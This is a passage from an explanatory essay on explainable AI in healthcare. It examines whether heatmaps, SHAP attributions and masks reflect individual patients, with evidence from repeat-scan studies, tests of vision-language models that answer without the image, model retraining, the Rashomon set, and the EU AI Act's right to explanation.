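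Böhle and colleagues did not test whether the fingerprints matched known subtypes or whether a second network would have produced the same ones, and they warn that heatmaps depend strongly on the classifier. A person's fingerprint should also stay consistent from one scan to the next. Some people in the study had up to three scans, but the researchers did not compare each person's maps over time. Later work has made this comparison for other networks, and a later section discusses the results.

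### When one input changes the effect of another

Explanations can also differ between patients for a mathematical reason that doesn't depend on any particular heatmap. Suppose a model predicts kidney injury using the score d × k, where d is the number of anti-inflammatory tablets a patient takes each day and k is the grade of existing kidney damage, from 0 to 3. One more daily tablet raises the score by k, so the drug's weight depends on how damaged the patient's kidneys already are.

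| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tablets a day, d | 2 | 2 |
| Grade of kidney damage, k | 1 | 3 |
| Score, d × k | 2 | 6 |
| Effect of one more tablet | +1 | +3 |
| Shapley value of the drug | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley values are calculated by counting an absent input as 0. The drug then adds nothing if it comes first and d × k if it comes second, so its average contribution is half the score.

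Both patients take two tablets, but the drug contributes three times as much for patient 2. An average weight of 2 points per tablet would be twice the true effect for patient 1 and two thirds of it for patient 2. A curve based only on the number of tablets would also fail, because it would give both patients the same contribution. Using a single number or curve for each drug would therefore give a false explanation for most patients.

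This does not rule out a general explanation, though. The rule "each tablet adds as many points as the grade of kidney damage" holds for every patient, and the additive models with pair terms display such rules as charts with two axes. General rules become harder to read when inputs combine in larger groups. Thirty laboratory values form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three, and a network can use all of them at once. No doctor could read that rule, but the part that concerns one patient may be short, and a local explanation would then be the only readable part of it. This seems to me a better argument for individual explanations than a general preference for distinct ones.

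Local attributions, however, hide the interaction that makes them necessary. Patient 2 might conclude from the Shapley value of 3 that stopping the drug would lower the score by 3 points, when it would lower it by all 6. Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar note in *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare* that inputs often act jointly, and that methods that score them one at a time do not show this directly. Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that heatmaps have the same limitation, since a pattern in the hippocampus might count as evidence only if some other area looks a certain way, and the map would not show that condition. A doctor can work out every number in the table from the general rule and the patient's values, but cannot recover the rule from the attributions alone.

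### What clinicians, patients and the law ask for

Imrie and colleagues think clinicians need a global explanation to help them decide whether to trust the model at all, and also the rationale for the patient in front of them. They think patients mainly want to know why they received their prediction and what they could change to improve it. These are the researchers' judgements, not survey results. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI players advised to see explainability as ‘tailored interpretability’* quotes Chris Paton, a doctor at the University of Oxford, making a similar point. He said that clinicians who see only a report on a screen have little idea how confident to be about a particular patient.

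Kyrimi, McLachlan and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI*, collected opinions more systematically by asking clinicians, developers and academics who study explanation to rate the qualities of a good medical explanation over two rounds. Of the 32 people who took part in the second round, 97% thought it important that an explanation suit its purpose, and 91% that it suit its user. The same proportion, 91%, wanted it to communicate how certain the prediction is, while 75% thought it important that an explanation remain stable when small changes in the input leave the output the same.

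These experts' apparent preference for tailoring over stability concerns whether an explanation fits its reader, not whether it differs between patients. A developer and a patient may need very different explanations of the same rule. The study also included no patients, so it cannot confirm what patients want.

The patient's question about what to change is the hardest to answer. Software can search for the smallest change that would alter a prediction. For patient 2, it might propose one tablet instead of two, which halves the model's score, but the lower score doesn't show what taking one tablet would do to the patient's kidneys.

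European law also provides for individual explanations in some cases. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

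The article does not require attributions or any account of the network's internal computation. A hospital might satisfy it by explaining that software rated a patient as low priority because of normal blood pressure and oxygen levels, and that a nurse accepted the rating. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, wants explanations that let people challenge a decision effectively. A general rule could be useful for that purpose, since a patient who knows it can check whether the hospital applied it correctly.

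Most of the networks discussed so far would probably fall outside Article 86 anyway. The article covers systems listed in Annex III, such as those used for emergency triage or the pricing of health insurance. AI in medical devices generally counts as high-risk under Annex I instead, so a network that only reads mammograms would not normally be covered.

It is not entirely clear when the right to explanation in Article 86 takes effect. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amendment published that July postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Commission's *Article 86* page places the right in Chapter IX, outside the postponed sections, so it formally applies already. However, Article 86 covers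 only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A hospital could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

### The case for relying on tests

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reject the idea that an individual explanation can justify an individual decision. A doctor has to interpret the explanation and usually cannot check that interpretation. In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with a heatmap that highlights a kidney. The doctor recognises the kidney and may assume that the network detected it too, but the network could have responded to something unrelated in the same place. Ghassemi and colleagues call this an interpretability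 gap. Doctors fill it with intuition, so a sensible-looking map can raise their confidence without any evidence that the prediction is right.

They conclude that trust should rest on thorough validation, which measures how well the network performs on patients whose data were not used to develop it, including patients from other hospitals. They also warn against requiring medical AI to be explainable. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy* describes a talk from the year before in which Ghassemi said that explanations can do harm by encouraging doctors to rely on bad advice. A later section covers experiments with clinicians that bear on this claim.

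The argument is narrower than its reputation suggests. As Imrie and colleagues point out, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations "can be extremely useful when applied to global AI processes". Ghassemi also wants auditors to use them to check for flaws and biases. On this view, general explanations are useful before a hospital buys the network, but individual explanations are not useful at the bedside. Sheu and Pardeshi recommend almost the reverse.

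Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument works mainly for images, where a single pixel means nothing. The inputs in a health record have clear meanings. If an explanation names body mass index and glucose, a doctor may be able to judge whether the prediction makes sense. A doctor might also notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and decide not to follow the model for that patient.

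This reply is right about the inputs but doesn't fully close the gap. A doctor who reads that glucose contributed 0.4 still has to guess what the comparison was and whether the effect depended on another input. With an additive model, the doctor can look at the glucose curve instead of guessing. The reply therefore supports built-in explanations of records better than SHAP charts for opaque networks.

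Validation also has a gap, because it produces averages. A network that is right for 95% of patients might be right for only 77% of the tenth who have a rare complication and 97% of the rest. The doctor needs to know which group this patient belongs to. Ghassemi's answer in the 2020 talk is to tell doctors when the model is likely to be wrong, for example because the training data included few patients of a certain kind. Such a warning would help with the individual patient without explaining the prediction. It would also provide the information about certainty that Kyrimi and colleagues' experts wanted. But developers can issue it only for groups they have thought to test.

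### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex London, whom Imrie and colleagues cite, defends opaque networks by comparing them with drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They were right to use both because experience and trials had shown benefits. London argues that medical knowledge of causes is patchy, so a well-tested result is often more reliable than the theory meant to explain it.

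Convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was wrong. Doctors could make a similar mistake with a readable model if they assumed that its curves showed causes. London sees the asthma pattern in the pneumonia data as an example. The prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, but it would have been a mistake to use it for a decision that nobody had tested. London would therefore approve each network only for specific tasks, after trials against current practice, and keep checking it afterwards.

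Cinà and colleagues answer that medicine does not treat all its tools like drugs. Only trained specialists may operate radiography machines, because hospitals want operators who understand how the machines can fail. They also argue that not knowing how a drug works is no model to follow, since doctors would be better off knowing.

A network's inputs also change with the scanner, the hospital's coding habits and the treatments in use, whereas a tablet contains the same compound everywhere. Retraining produces a new network that the old trial did not test. London's continued checks would catch some of the resulting failures, but only after they had begun to affect predictions for patients.

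London's other concern is that patients will suffer if hospitals choose a readable model over a more accurate opaque one. That is true if doctors use both equally well, but they may not, so the more accurate model may not lead to more accurate decisions. Suppose an opaque model is right 95% of the time, a readable one 93%, and doctors on their own 80%. If doctors followed the opaque model in a random 50% of cases and the readable one in a random 90%, they would be right 87.5% of the time with the opaque model and 91.7% with the readable one. These numbers are invented, and explanations could just as well make doctors follow wrong advice.

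### What a test can miss

The most serious objection to relying on validation is that a network can do well on past data by using a shortcut, as the networks that recognised collapsed lungs by their drains did. Suppose a test set has 1,000 X-rays, 200 of which show a collapsed lung, and only 160 patients, all with collapsed lungs, already have a drain. A network that detects only drains would find 160 of the 200 cases and raise no false alarms, for an accuracy of 96%. But it would find no cases in an emergency department, where patients don't have drains yet.

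A larger test set would not reveal the problem, because it would only estimate the misleading 96% more precisely. Data from another hospital might not reveal it either, since doctors there also treat collapsed lungs with drains. A readable model could show the shortcut at once, for example if one of its prototypes was a piece of tubing. An ordinary heatmap might not, because the drain lies in the chest, and highlighting there could look like a correct diagnosis. Ghassemi and colleagues describe this gap.

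Defenders of validation can reply that the test was bad. The detector is meant for untreated patients, so its developers should have tested it on them, as London's rule about specific tasks would require. That is correct, and here anyone who knew about the drains could have designed the right test. Designing one is harder when nobody suspects the shortcut. The doctors who saw a dip at exactly 332 in the intensive care model had not been looking for missing measurements, and it is not obvious what test would have revealed them.

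A randomised trial in emergency patients would probably expose the drain detector too, but only after some patients had had a diagnosis missed. Cinà and colleagues therefore suggest that developers use explanations before a trial to discard models that make no clinical sense. They note that trials are slow and costly, and that participants often differ from the patients doctors see in practice. Kyrimi and colleagues likewise treat explanation and validation as separate requirements. For now, hospitals seldom have the evidence that London's comparison with drugs assumes, as Lunde's count of devices showed.

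## Do explanations change between patients and visits because the disease does?

If heatmaps show the pattern of disease particular to each patient, one network's heatmaps for two scans of the same patient taken a short time apart should agree closely, since few chronic diseases change much in a week. They should also agree more closely than heatmaps for two different patients.

Comparing explanations only between patients, or only between visits by the same patient, can mislead. If explanations of one patient's scans a week apart correlate at 0.9, but so do explanations of different patients' scans, they contain nothing specific to the patient. If both correlations are 0.2, the explanations differ between patients mainly because they are noisy.

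### Brain scans two years apart

Bhat and colleagues compared explanations between patients and between visits, using scans from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large study of ageing and dementia. Their network predicts scores on two cognitive tests, including the widely used Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE), from functional MRI, which records brain activity while a person lies still. Software divides the brain into 200 regions and computes how closely the activity in each pair rises and falls together, which gives 19,900 connections per scan.

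To explain a prediction, the researchers grouped the regions into seven brain systems, such as the visual system. They removed each system in turn by setting all its connections to zero, and computed

Iₙ = ŷ − ŷ₋ₙ

where ŷ is the score predicted from the whole scan and ŷ₋ₙ the score predicted without system n. The explanation of a scan is the resulting list of seven numbers. To compare two scans, they ranked the systems in each and computed the rank correlation, which for seven items is

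ρ = 1 − Σd²/56

where d is the number of places a system moves between the two rankings. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The last column below shows a change in the ranking that would produce roughly the same value.

| Explanations compared | People | Average ρ for the two tests | Equivalent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one session | 132 | 0.95 and 0.95 | Two neighbouring systems swap places |
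| One person's first and later visits | 74 | 0.61 and 0.62 | The top system falls to fifth and the last two swap |
| One person's first visit and another's later visits | 74 | 0.46 and 0.47 | The top system falls to sixth |

The two halves are alternate images from the same session, so they cover the same minutes in the same scanner. Their close agreement shows that a session contains enough images for a steady ranking, but not whether the ranking would be the same on another day. Bhat and colleagues therefore advise treating such figures as an upper bound. For the 74 people with later visits, the halves agreed about as closely, at 0.93 to 0.94.

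The 74 people supplied 205 pairs of visits, each a person's first visit and a later one. People had between one and twelve later visits, so the researchers first averaged within each person.

The figures for different people come from a permutation test. The researchers randomly matched each person's first visit with all the later visits of somebody else, computed the average agreement, and repeated this 10,000 times. For the MMSE, the averages centred on 0.463, with a standard deviation of 0.021 and a maximum of 0.549. Correctly matched visits averaged 0.609, almost seven standard deviations above the centre, so the explanations almost certainly contain something specific to the person.

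The rankings contain little information specific to each person, though. Most of the agreement between a person's visits also appears between strangers, and agreement within a person is only about 0.15 higher. The seven standard deviations describe an average over 74 people, which is far more stable than any one person's result. For a tenth of the people, agreement between their own visits was about 0.34 or less, which is below the average for strangers. I would not want a doctor to treat such a ranking as a description of one patient's disease.

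Bhat and colleagues give two reasons why strangers' explanations were so similar. Some of the similarity is arithmetic, because a connection between two systems disappears when either is removed, which ties their importance together in every patient. The network was also a weak predictor, explaining about 5% of the variation in MMSE scores and 9% in the other test, and it may have responded mainly to features that most brains share. A better network might produce more individual explanations. The researchers add that agreement between strangers was already so high that it left little room for higher agreement, so they may have underestimated the part of the explanations specific to each patient.

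### Why agreement fell between visits

Disease progression could explain some of the fall in agreement from 0.95 to 0.61. The median gap between visits was 24 months, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than four years. Alzheimer's disease can advance considerably in that time, and a correct explanation might change with it. If disease progression was the cause, agreement should have been lower after longer gaps and in people whose memory had declined. Bhat and colleagues did not include the length of the gap in their analysis, so we cannot tell from their study whether it was.

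Measurement could also account for much of the variation. The scans came from 53 sites with very different settings, and the time between images ranged from 0.6 to 6 seconds. Bhat and colleagues used a statistical correction called harmonisation to reduce such differences when they compared halves of a session but not when they compared visits, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. Functional MRI measurements also tend to vary when repeated. The study cites a review that put the average reliability of a single connection at about 0.29, where 1 would be perfect.

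Scanning the same people again within a week or two would help separate these causes. Agreement close to 0.95 would suggest that disease or ageing explains most of the change over two years, while agreement close to 0.61 would mean that the ranking varies about as much even when the disease has barely progressed.

### Brain scans six months apart

A study with a shorter gap between scans had somewhat more encouraging results for individual explanations, although it did not use neural networks. *Reconstructing Subject-Specific Effect Maps* (Konukoglu and Glocker, 2018) studied 268 people from ADNI, 129 of them with Alzheimer's, who had structural scans six months apart. It measured the thickness of the cortex at 10,242 points, then used simple classifiers to mark the points that suggested Alzheimer's in each person.

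The overlap of two maps is twice the number of points marked in both, divided by the sum of the numbers marked in each. If both maps mark 100 points and 60 coincide, the overlap is 120/200, or 0.6. With a classifier that considers each point separately, a person's two maps overlapped more than the maps of different people. The overlap was also higher in people with Alzheimer's than in healthy people, as one would expect if the maps partly show the disease, because a healthy brain has little to mark except noise.

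The size of the marked area was related to MMSE scores and to levels, in the fluid around the brain and spine, of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's. This is further evidence that differences between maps can reflect disease. But the analysis combined patients with healthy people, so it may mostly show that the maps distinguish the two groups.

Konukoglu and Glocker trained the classifiers separately on the earlier and later scans. The model therefore changed along with the scan, which probably lowered the agreement. The effect may have been largest for a version of logistic regression that relies on as few points as possible, since the points it selects depend heavily on the training data. Its maps overlapped much less than those of the classifier that considers each point separately.

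They also developed a way to clean the maps. It retrains the classifier on 100 resampled versions of the data to find the points that vary most, and pulls these unreliable points towards zero. It also pulls neighbouring points towards each other where they usually agree in other patients. With more of this smoothing, one person's two maps overlapped more. The overlap between different people's maps also increased, but more slowly, so some of the extra stability came from making everyone's map more alike. Very strong smoothing also weakened the maps' relation to the disease markers in some cases.

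### Predictions five minutes apart

*Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (Yadav and Subbian, 2025) trains a network to predict every five minutes whether an intensive care patient's circulation will fail within 12 hours. The network takes in 231 measurements and treatments at each of the 2,016 time points in a week's stay, which makes 465,696 values, each with its own attribution.

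Yadav and Subbian applied 14 explanation methods to two patients whose records covered a full week and included more than one period of circulatory failure. For each patient, they compared the maps for two consecutive predictions, made five minutes apart. The maps differed sharply with SHAP and with methods that use derivatives or remove inputs, although a patient's condition should hardly change in that time. They compared the maps by eye, without computing a similarity score, so the study illustrates the problem but does not measure how common or how large it is.

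The layout of the maps may explain some of the difference. Many of the methods assigned most of the attribution to the latest readings. Suppose that low blood pressure at 10:00 has an attribution of 0.8 in one map, and low blood pressure at 10:05 has 0.8 in the next. A cell-by-cell comparison would show no overlap, but a nurse would read both maps as "low blood pressure". Adding up each measurement's attributions over time would remove this difference. Yadav and Subbian did not try this, and they note that there is no clear method for combining such maps.

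The record can also change within five minutes, for example when a laboratory result arrives or a nurse starts a drug. And all four predictions came from periods when the patients were already in circulatory failure. The network's task is to predict failure in patients who are not yet in it, so the maps may explain outputs that the network never learned to get right.

The network's design prevents it from using readings taken after the time of the prediction. Yet with several methods that remove or shuffle inputs, the maps depended on later readings. This dependence must be an artefact of the explanation method rather than an effect of the patient's disease.

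### Smoothing masks and what they may hide

Yadav and Subbian recommend two methods, DynaMask and ExtremalMask, that learn which values matter. Both give every value in the record a mask, a number that sets how much of the value to keep, and replace the rest with something less informative. DynaMask replaces it with a blurred version of the nearby readings, while ExtremalMask learns a replacement from the whole record.

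DynaMask then adjusts the masks to keep the network's prediction the same while preserving as few values as possible. It also penalizes masks that change abruptly from one time point to the next, so its explanations are smooth even when the network's use of the data changes abruptly.

Suppose one sudden drop in blood pressure determines a prediction. Over five time points, an accurate mask would be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, which has two jumps of size 1. A mask of 0.2 at every point has the same total and no jumps. If developers give the penalty on jumps enough weight, the optimization will produce the flat mask even though it preserves the prediction less well. A doctor would see a mild, steady influence of blood pressure and miss the drop.

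For the two patients, the masks varied less over time than the other methods' maps, and their values rose as circulatory failure approached. That is medically plausible, but Yadav and Subbian did not test whether the masks were more faithful to the network, which they could have done by removing the values each method ranked highest and measuring how much the prediction changed. The comparison was also uneven because a mask method produces one map for the whole stay, so there were no separate masks for consecutive predictions that could have disagreed. The researchers intend these explanations for developers debugging a model and leave tests with clinicians to future work.

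### The same networks with different patients

A fixed network's general explanation can also change when the network is applied to a new group of patients. In *Multimodal Cross-Attention Deep Learning for Explainable Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis*, Brima, Atemkeng and colleagues (2026) developed networks with 6,479 records from ADNI and applied them to 1,703 records from OASIS-3, a study that mostly recruits people without dementia. One network used only seven clinical and personal details, including age, education and the MMSE score. SHAP ranked the MMSE first in both groups, but the order of the other inputs changed for each diagnosis.

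The MMSE's stable first place is unsurprising because, as Brima and colleagues note, the test is closely related to how doctors make the diagnosis. A network that predicts the diagnosis would probably rely on it anywhere. They also report correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 between importance rankings, but these compare SHAP with another attribution method, Integrated Gradients, within each group. They don't measure agreement between the two groups.

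The mix of patients alone could have caused the changes further down the ranking, since 19% of the ADNI records came from people with Alzheimer's, compared with 5% in OASIS-3. Recruitment and scanning also differed, and Brima and colleagues say they cannot attribute the changes to any single difference. The changes therefore do not show that Alzheimer's has different causes in the two groups. Grad-CAM++ heatmaps from their image networks also looked different in OASIS-3, but the researchers compared only a few example patients, and the networks' predictions for these patients changed as well.

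### Heatmaps that would suit any patient

Explanations can also vary too little. If a heatmap marks the same area in everyone with a given diagnosis, it will be very stable and often in the right place, even if it doesn't depend on the individual patient's scan.

A team led by Parameswari Krishnamurthy at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad tested heatmaps from four models that process both images and text (MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and LLaVA-1.5). The team compared the heatmaps with areas that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays from three public datasets and an extra group of patients with collapsed lungs. The Russian technology site iXBT reports the main result in *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026) ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps"): on typical cases, the heatmaps were no more accurate than simple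 anatomical templates based on averaged data.

A template marks where a finding usually lies. Like the mismatched visits in Bhat and colleagues' test, it shows how well an explanation can do without any information about the patient. A model that only ties with the template may still have used the scan. Suppose that fluid usually collects at the base of the lung. If a patient's fluid is there, a model that uses the scan and one that always marks the usual place will both be correct. If the fluid is trapped higher up, only the model that uses the scan will mark it correctly. On atypical cases like this, MAIRA-2 and MedGemma did mark areas that depended on the individual image.

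The models may also place their heatmaps partly according to the diagnosis. The New Indian Express reports that the heatmaps became less accurate when the team removed diagnostic information. Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, suggests that a model may diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. Two patients with the same diagnosis could then get very similar heatmaps even if their disease was in different places.

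Other tests of models that combine images and text gave similar results. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) measured how much of a model's attention fell on the area radiologists had marked. The overlap was never greater than with shifted or randomly placed areas. One model, LLaVA-RAD, gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its heatmaps could hardly have shown what in the image led to the answer. Two ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed the same tests, so the tests can detect a heatmap that depends on the image, and the problem does not affect every network that reads X-rays.

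A model can answer questions about X-rays accurately without seeing them. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a version of MedGemma that receives only text answered 84% of 80 such questions correctly, while two human readers who saw the images got 81% and 59%. When the researchers covered the relevant finding in the image, a version of MedGemma that does receive images changed 43% of its correct answers, while LLaVA-Med and one human reader changed none of theirs. A model whose answers stay the same has therefore not necessarily ignored the image.

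Anatomy may also affect how good an ordinary classifier's heatmaps look. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), the brightest point of a Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the area an expert had marked 96% of the time for enlarged hearts in one dataset, but only 5% of the time for thickening of the lining around the lungs in another. The heart is in nearly the same place in everyone, so a fixed template would also do well, whereas the lining can thicken almost anywhere along the edge of the lungs. But an enlarged heart is also a much bigger target, and the datasets differ, so we can't tell from these figures how much the classifier relied on anatomy.

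Small findings are a better test because their position varies widely. *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) shows examples in which every model's attributions for a nodule or mass spread across the lung instead of concentrating on the lesion. Such a map would fit almost any patient with a nodule in that lung.

Radiologists may not object to maps like these. In the Hyderabad team's reader study of 124 cases, two radiologists rated MedGemma's heatmaps above MAIRA-2's, although MAIRA-2's overlapped more with the marked areas. The team suggests that a broader heatmap can be more useful because radiologists also examine the area around an abnormality to judge how far the disease extends. That may well be true, but a broad heatmap is also more likely to fit other patients, so a radiologist's approval is weak evidence that the heatmap came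 from this patient's scan. Developers could test this by swapping heatmaps between patients with the same diagnosis and checking whether each patient's own heatmap fits the marked areas better than the swapped one.

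## Can an explanation be independent of the trained model?

The repeat-scan studies changed the patient's data but not the network. Other researchers have instead retrained the network, kept the data fixed and compared the explanations. The explanations usually change, and a 2026 theorem shows that for some explanations no method can prevent this. Researchers disagree about whether an explanation should stay the same when the network changes.

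### Retraining the same network

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, several times to detect oedema (excess fluid in the lungs) using 77,483 chest X-rays, changing only the random seed or the order of the training images. They then explained each network's predictions with SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline image to the real one.

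To compare two networks, they collected both networks' explanations of the test images and trained a simple classifier to tell which network each explanation came from. If M is this classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the explanations is

C = 1 − average of 2|M − 0.5|

where the average covers all the pairs of networks compared. A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives C = 1. One that is always right gives C = 0. For SHAP, the results were:

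| Model | Images | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Chest X-rays | 76% | 33% |
| Three DenseNets that vote | Chest X-rays | 81% | 34% |
| Six kinds of deep network | Handwritten digits | 95% to 99% | 0% to 22% |
| Support vector machine | Handwritten digits | 94% | 94% |

A consistency of 33% means that the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time. With Integrated Gradients, the DenseNets' consistency was only 17%. The support vector machine is a kernel method, which classifies a new image by its similarity to selected training images. Its explanations were so alike that the classifier identified the right model only about 53% of the time.

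The paper's headline figures, 33% for deep networks and 94% for kernel methods, come from two different tasks. On the digits alone, the gap is even wider. But the support vector machine's training problem has a single best solution, which the algorithm reaches whatever the seed. Its explanations would therefore be stable even if it relied on the wrong pixels, so its high score is not evidence that they are better.

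The consistency score can also mislead. If two networks mark exactly the same areas of the lungs, but one also gives the top left pixel a tiny attribution in every image, the classifier can tell their maps apart perfectly and C is 0, although a radiologist would see no difference. Now suppose one network marks the left lung in patient 1 and the right lung in patient 2, while another does the reverse. Both networks produce the same maps across the two patients, so the classifier can only guess and C is 1, although the explanations disagree for each patient.

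Watson and colleagues also compared the SHAP maps of two retrained networks on three random X-rays. The maps differed in the lungs and heart as well as in the background. Poor explanation methods do not seem to be the main cause of such differences, because two standard measures of explanation quality correlated only weakly with consistency across all the models. In networks trained on the digits, the last layer was similar after retraining but the earlier layers were very different, so the networks had reached similar predictions in different ways.

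### Other training data and other architectures

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023), in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, compared maps image by image. They trained 20 networks to diagnose glaucoma from photographs of the optic nerve head, using four architectures and five versions of the training data, each leaving out a different fifth. They divided every photograph into six optic disc sectors and the background, and computed how much of a map's brightest area fell in each. The 148 test images gave 1,036 numbers per network, which they compared by rank correlation.

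For VGG19 and InceptionV3, the median correlations between networks trained on different versions of the data were mostly between 0 and 0.25. They were higher for the other two architectures, ResNet50 and Xception, with some above 0.5. Correlations between architectures averaged about 0.125, and some were negative. The correlation between a trained network and one with random weights reached about 0.25 at most, so two trained VGG19 networks were often correlated no more strongly than a trained and an untrained one might be.

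Arun and colleagues found the same order in a 2021 study of chest X-rays, which Sigut and colleagues discuss. Arun's group trained two copies of InceptionV3 to detect pneumonia, starting from different random weights. How much the copies' maps agreed depended heavily on the explanation method. With every method, maps from copies of one architecture tended to agree more than maps from different architectures.

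Sigut and colleagues warn against blaming the explanation method for low agreement. If several parts of the optic disc contain the same information about glaucoma, one network can learn to use the upper rim and another the lower rim. Faithful maps of the two networks should then differ. This is the image equivalent of one model relying on urea and another on creatinine.

### Gene lists that depend on the tuning grid

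Explanations also depend on settings that developers choose. One is the strength of regularisation, a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. Developers usually try a range of strengths, called a grid. Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, fitted 10,000 logistic regressions to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity, using 100 strengths on each of 100 splits of the data.

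The most strongly and most weakly regularised models differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. The gene HMGCS2 was among the top 50 in 73 of the 100 splits with strong regularisation and in none with weak regularisation, while CCK was among the top 50 in 2 splits with strong regularisation and 87 with weak. Part of the reason is probably that with very strong regularisation, a gene's weight mainly reflects its own association with cancer, while with weak regularisation it depends more on what the gene adds to all the others.

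Many genetics researchers average explanations over such a grid and report the top genes. Bensmail simulated this practice and found that the reported list shared 41 of its 50 genes with its closest single model. The closest model depended on where the researcher centred the grid (rank correlation 0.92 over 350 simulated researchers). HMGCS2 appeared in none of 50 lists from a conventional grid. In 43 of 50 cases, the list combined genes from both extremes more fully than any of the models whose explanations were averaged, so no model with a known accuracy used that combination.

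This limits what averaging methods such as DASH can achieve. Averaging over enough seeds makes the result independent of the seed, but it still depends on which models the researcher chose to average. The averages can also hide much larger disagreements. Bensmail reconstructed a published biomarker study and refitted its model on 20 resamples of the patients. The closest refit contained only 23 of the 50 genes in the averaged list, and no gene from that list appeared in all 20 refits.

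Most of these results come from linear models. Bensmail also trained a deep network on the cancer data with different seeds. Most runs produced attributions in the same direction, but a minority reversed it.

### Opposite maps from networks with the same output

In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) found similar reversals in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a list of numbers for each. A quick way to explain such a network is to apply its final classification step to each patch separately and draw the scores as a map. In 19 of 25 trained classifiers, the object scored higher than the background in at least two thirds of the images, as people usually expect. In four others, the background usually scored higher, although these networks also classified accurately.

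The researchers then trained small transformers on artificial images, each with an object hidden in random noise. They used 147 combinations of task and data, with three seeds for each. The kind of data made one pattern more likely, but different seeds could still produce different patterns with the same task and data.

Such reversals can occur even when two networks compute the same thing. Suppose a network stores the evidence for a tumour in each patch, 3 where the tumour is and 1 elsewhere, and then adds up the numbers. A second network could store −3 and −1 and reverse the sign of the total, which gives the same prediction. A map of the stored numbers would be brightest over the tumour in the first network and darkest there in the second. Schaffer and colleagues prove a similar result for a very small transformer: many sets of weights give the same optimal outputs, but some of these sets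 produce normal maps and others reversed ones.

SHAP would give both networks in this example the same attributions because it uses only inputs and outputs. Explanations based on a network's internal numbers therefore have an additional reason to vary. The study did not test medical images or heatmaps based on derivatives, so it does not show how often Grad-CAM maps reverse in a hospital.

### Disagreement between methods is a separate problem

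Retraining changes the model being explained, but two methods can also give different explanations of the same model. When Sigut and colleagues applied several methods to the same glaucoma network, methods based on similar calculations gave the most similar results. Grad-CAM and occlusion agreed poorly with the other methods and with each other.

Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2023) used records from two Australian hospital datasets in *Evaluation of Popular XAI Applied to Clinical Prediction Models*. One of their networks predicted whether a patient on a ward would deteriorate within eight hours. They explained it with SHAP and with Deep Taylor Decomposition, which passes the output back through the layers. In the first run, both methods listed the same five inputs as most important overall, but SHAP put oxygen saturation first and Deep Taylor Decomposition put the number of recorded vital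 signs first. For a network that predicted readmission, the two methods shared only three of their top five inputs.

Agreement was lower for individual patients. The comparison also included SHAP applied to a model made of decision trees. The explanations had the same top factor for 84% of patients in the deterioration data, but the same top three for fewer than 3%. These figures combine differences between methods with differences between models, so it is unclear from them which mattered more. They may also overstate the practical disagreement, because pulse, blood pressure and oxygen readings are related, and a doctor might reach the same conclusion from different selections of them.

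When explanation methods disagree, a hospital can decide what it wants to know and always use the method that answers that question. But a faithful explanation could still change when the hospital retrains the network.

### The Rashomon set

How much an explanation can change depends on how different the equally good models are. Let L(f) be the error of model f, and let f* be the best model of a given kind. The Rashomon set for a tolerance ε is

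R(ε) = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

so the limit on error is set relative to the best model.

For a linear model with two standardised inputs, x₁ and x₂, we can calculate how far this set extends. Suppose the best model gives both inputs a weight of 1. Move an amount δ of weight from the second input to the first. The prediction then changes by δ(x₁ − x₂), and if the inputs have correlation ρ, the mean squared error rises by 2(1 − ρ)δ². The model stays in the Rashomon set as long as

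δ ≤ √( ε / (2(1 − ρ)) )

With a tolerance of 0.1 and uncorrelated inputs, δ can be at most 0.22. With a correlation of 0.8 it can reach 0.5, which is enough to produce either of the urea and creatinine models. With a correlation of 0.98 it can reach 1.58, so one of the weights can become negative. The set is therefore long and narrow, and longest in the direction that exchanges one correlated input for the other.

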